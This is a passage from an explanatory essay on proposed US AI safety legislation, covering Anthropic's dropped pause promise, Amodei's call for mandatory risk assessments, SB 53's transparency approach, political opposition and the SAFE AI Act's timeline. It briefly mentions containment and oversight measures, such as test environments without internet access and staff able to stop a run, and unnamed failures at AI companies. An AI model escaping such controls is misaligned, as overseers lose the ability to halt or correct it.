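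A law could also reduce the competitive disadvantage of holding back, because it would bind every American developer. Anthropic gave that disadvantage as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now supports such a law. On 30 November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. American law cannot bind those states, so part of the competition problem would remain.

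The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to measure what a good standard would require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposed plan for federal rules and found that the plan's most important parts, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depended on methods that did not yet exist. OpenAI and Anthropic's trouble setting and applying their own thresholds supports this. A threshold that Congress wrote into law might be wrong from the start and hard to change.

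Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a response to this difficulty, because the law starts with transparency and uses the results to design later rules. This approach has produced public frameworks and given regulators some information about internal use. But the evidence comes mostly from the companies, and in California much of what they report about internal use and incidents is confidential, so researchers and other states can learn little from it.

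Some opponents object to the aim itself. Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson said only that Congress should not rush. His caution also carries a political risk, since a poll by AP and the research centre NORC that month found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

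The argument about measurement is a strong objection to fixed capability thresholds but a much weaker one to basic rules of conduct. An inspector can check that a test environment has no open internet connection, that someone on duty can stop a run, or that a company reported a break-in on time, all without a new science of evaluation. Those rules would have addressed several of the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Congress could pass them now and let a regulator set and revise the technical thresholds later.

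The SAFE AI Act partly follows this pattern. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would start after 18 months. The delay would give the regulator time to hire staff and develop tests, but it would be long by the industry's standards. If the bill became law in January 2027, most of its rules would take effect in mid-2028. By comparison, less than five months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra.
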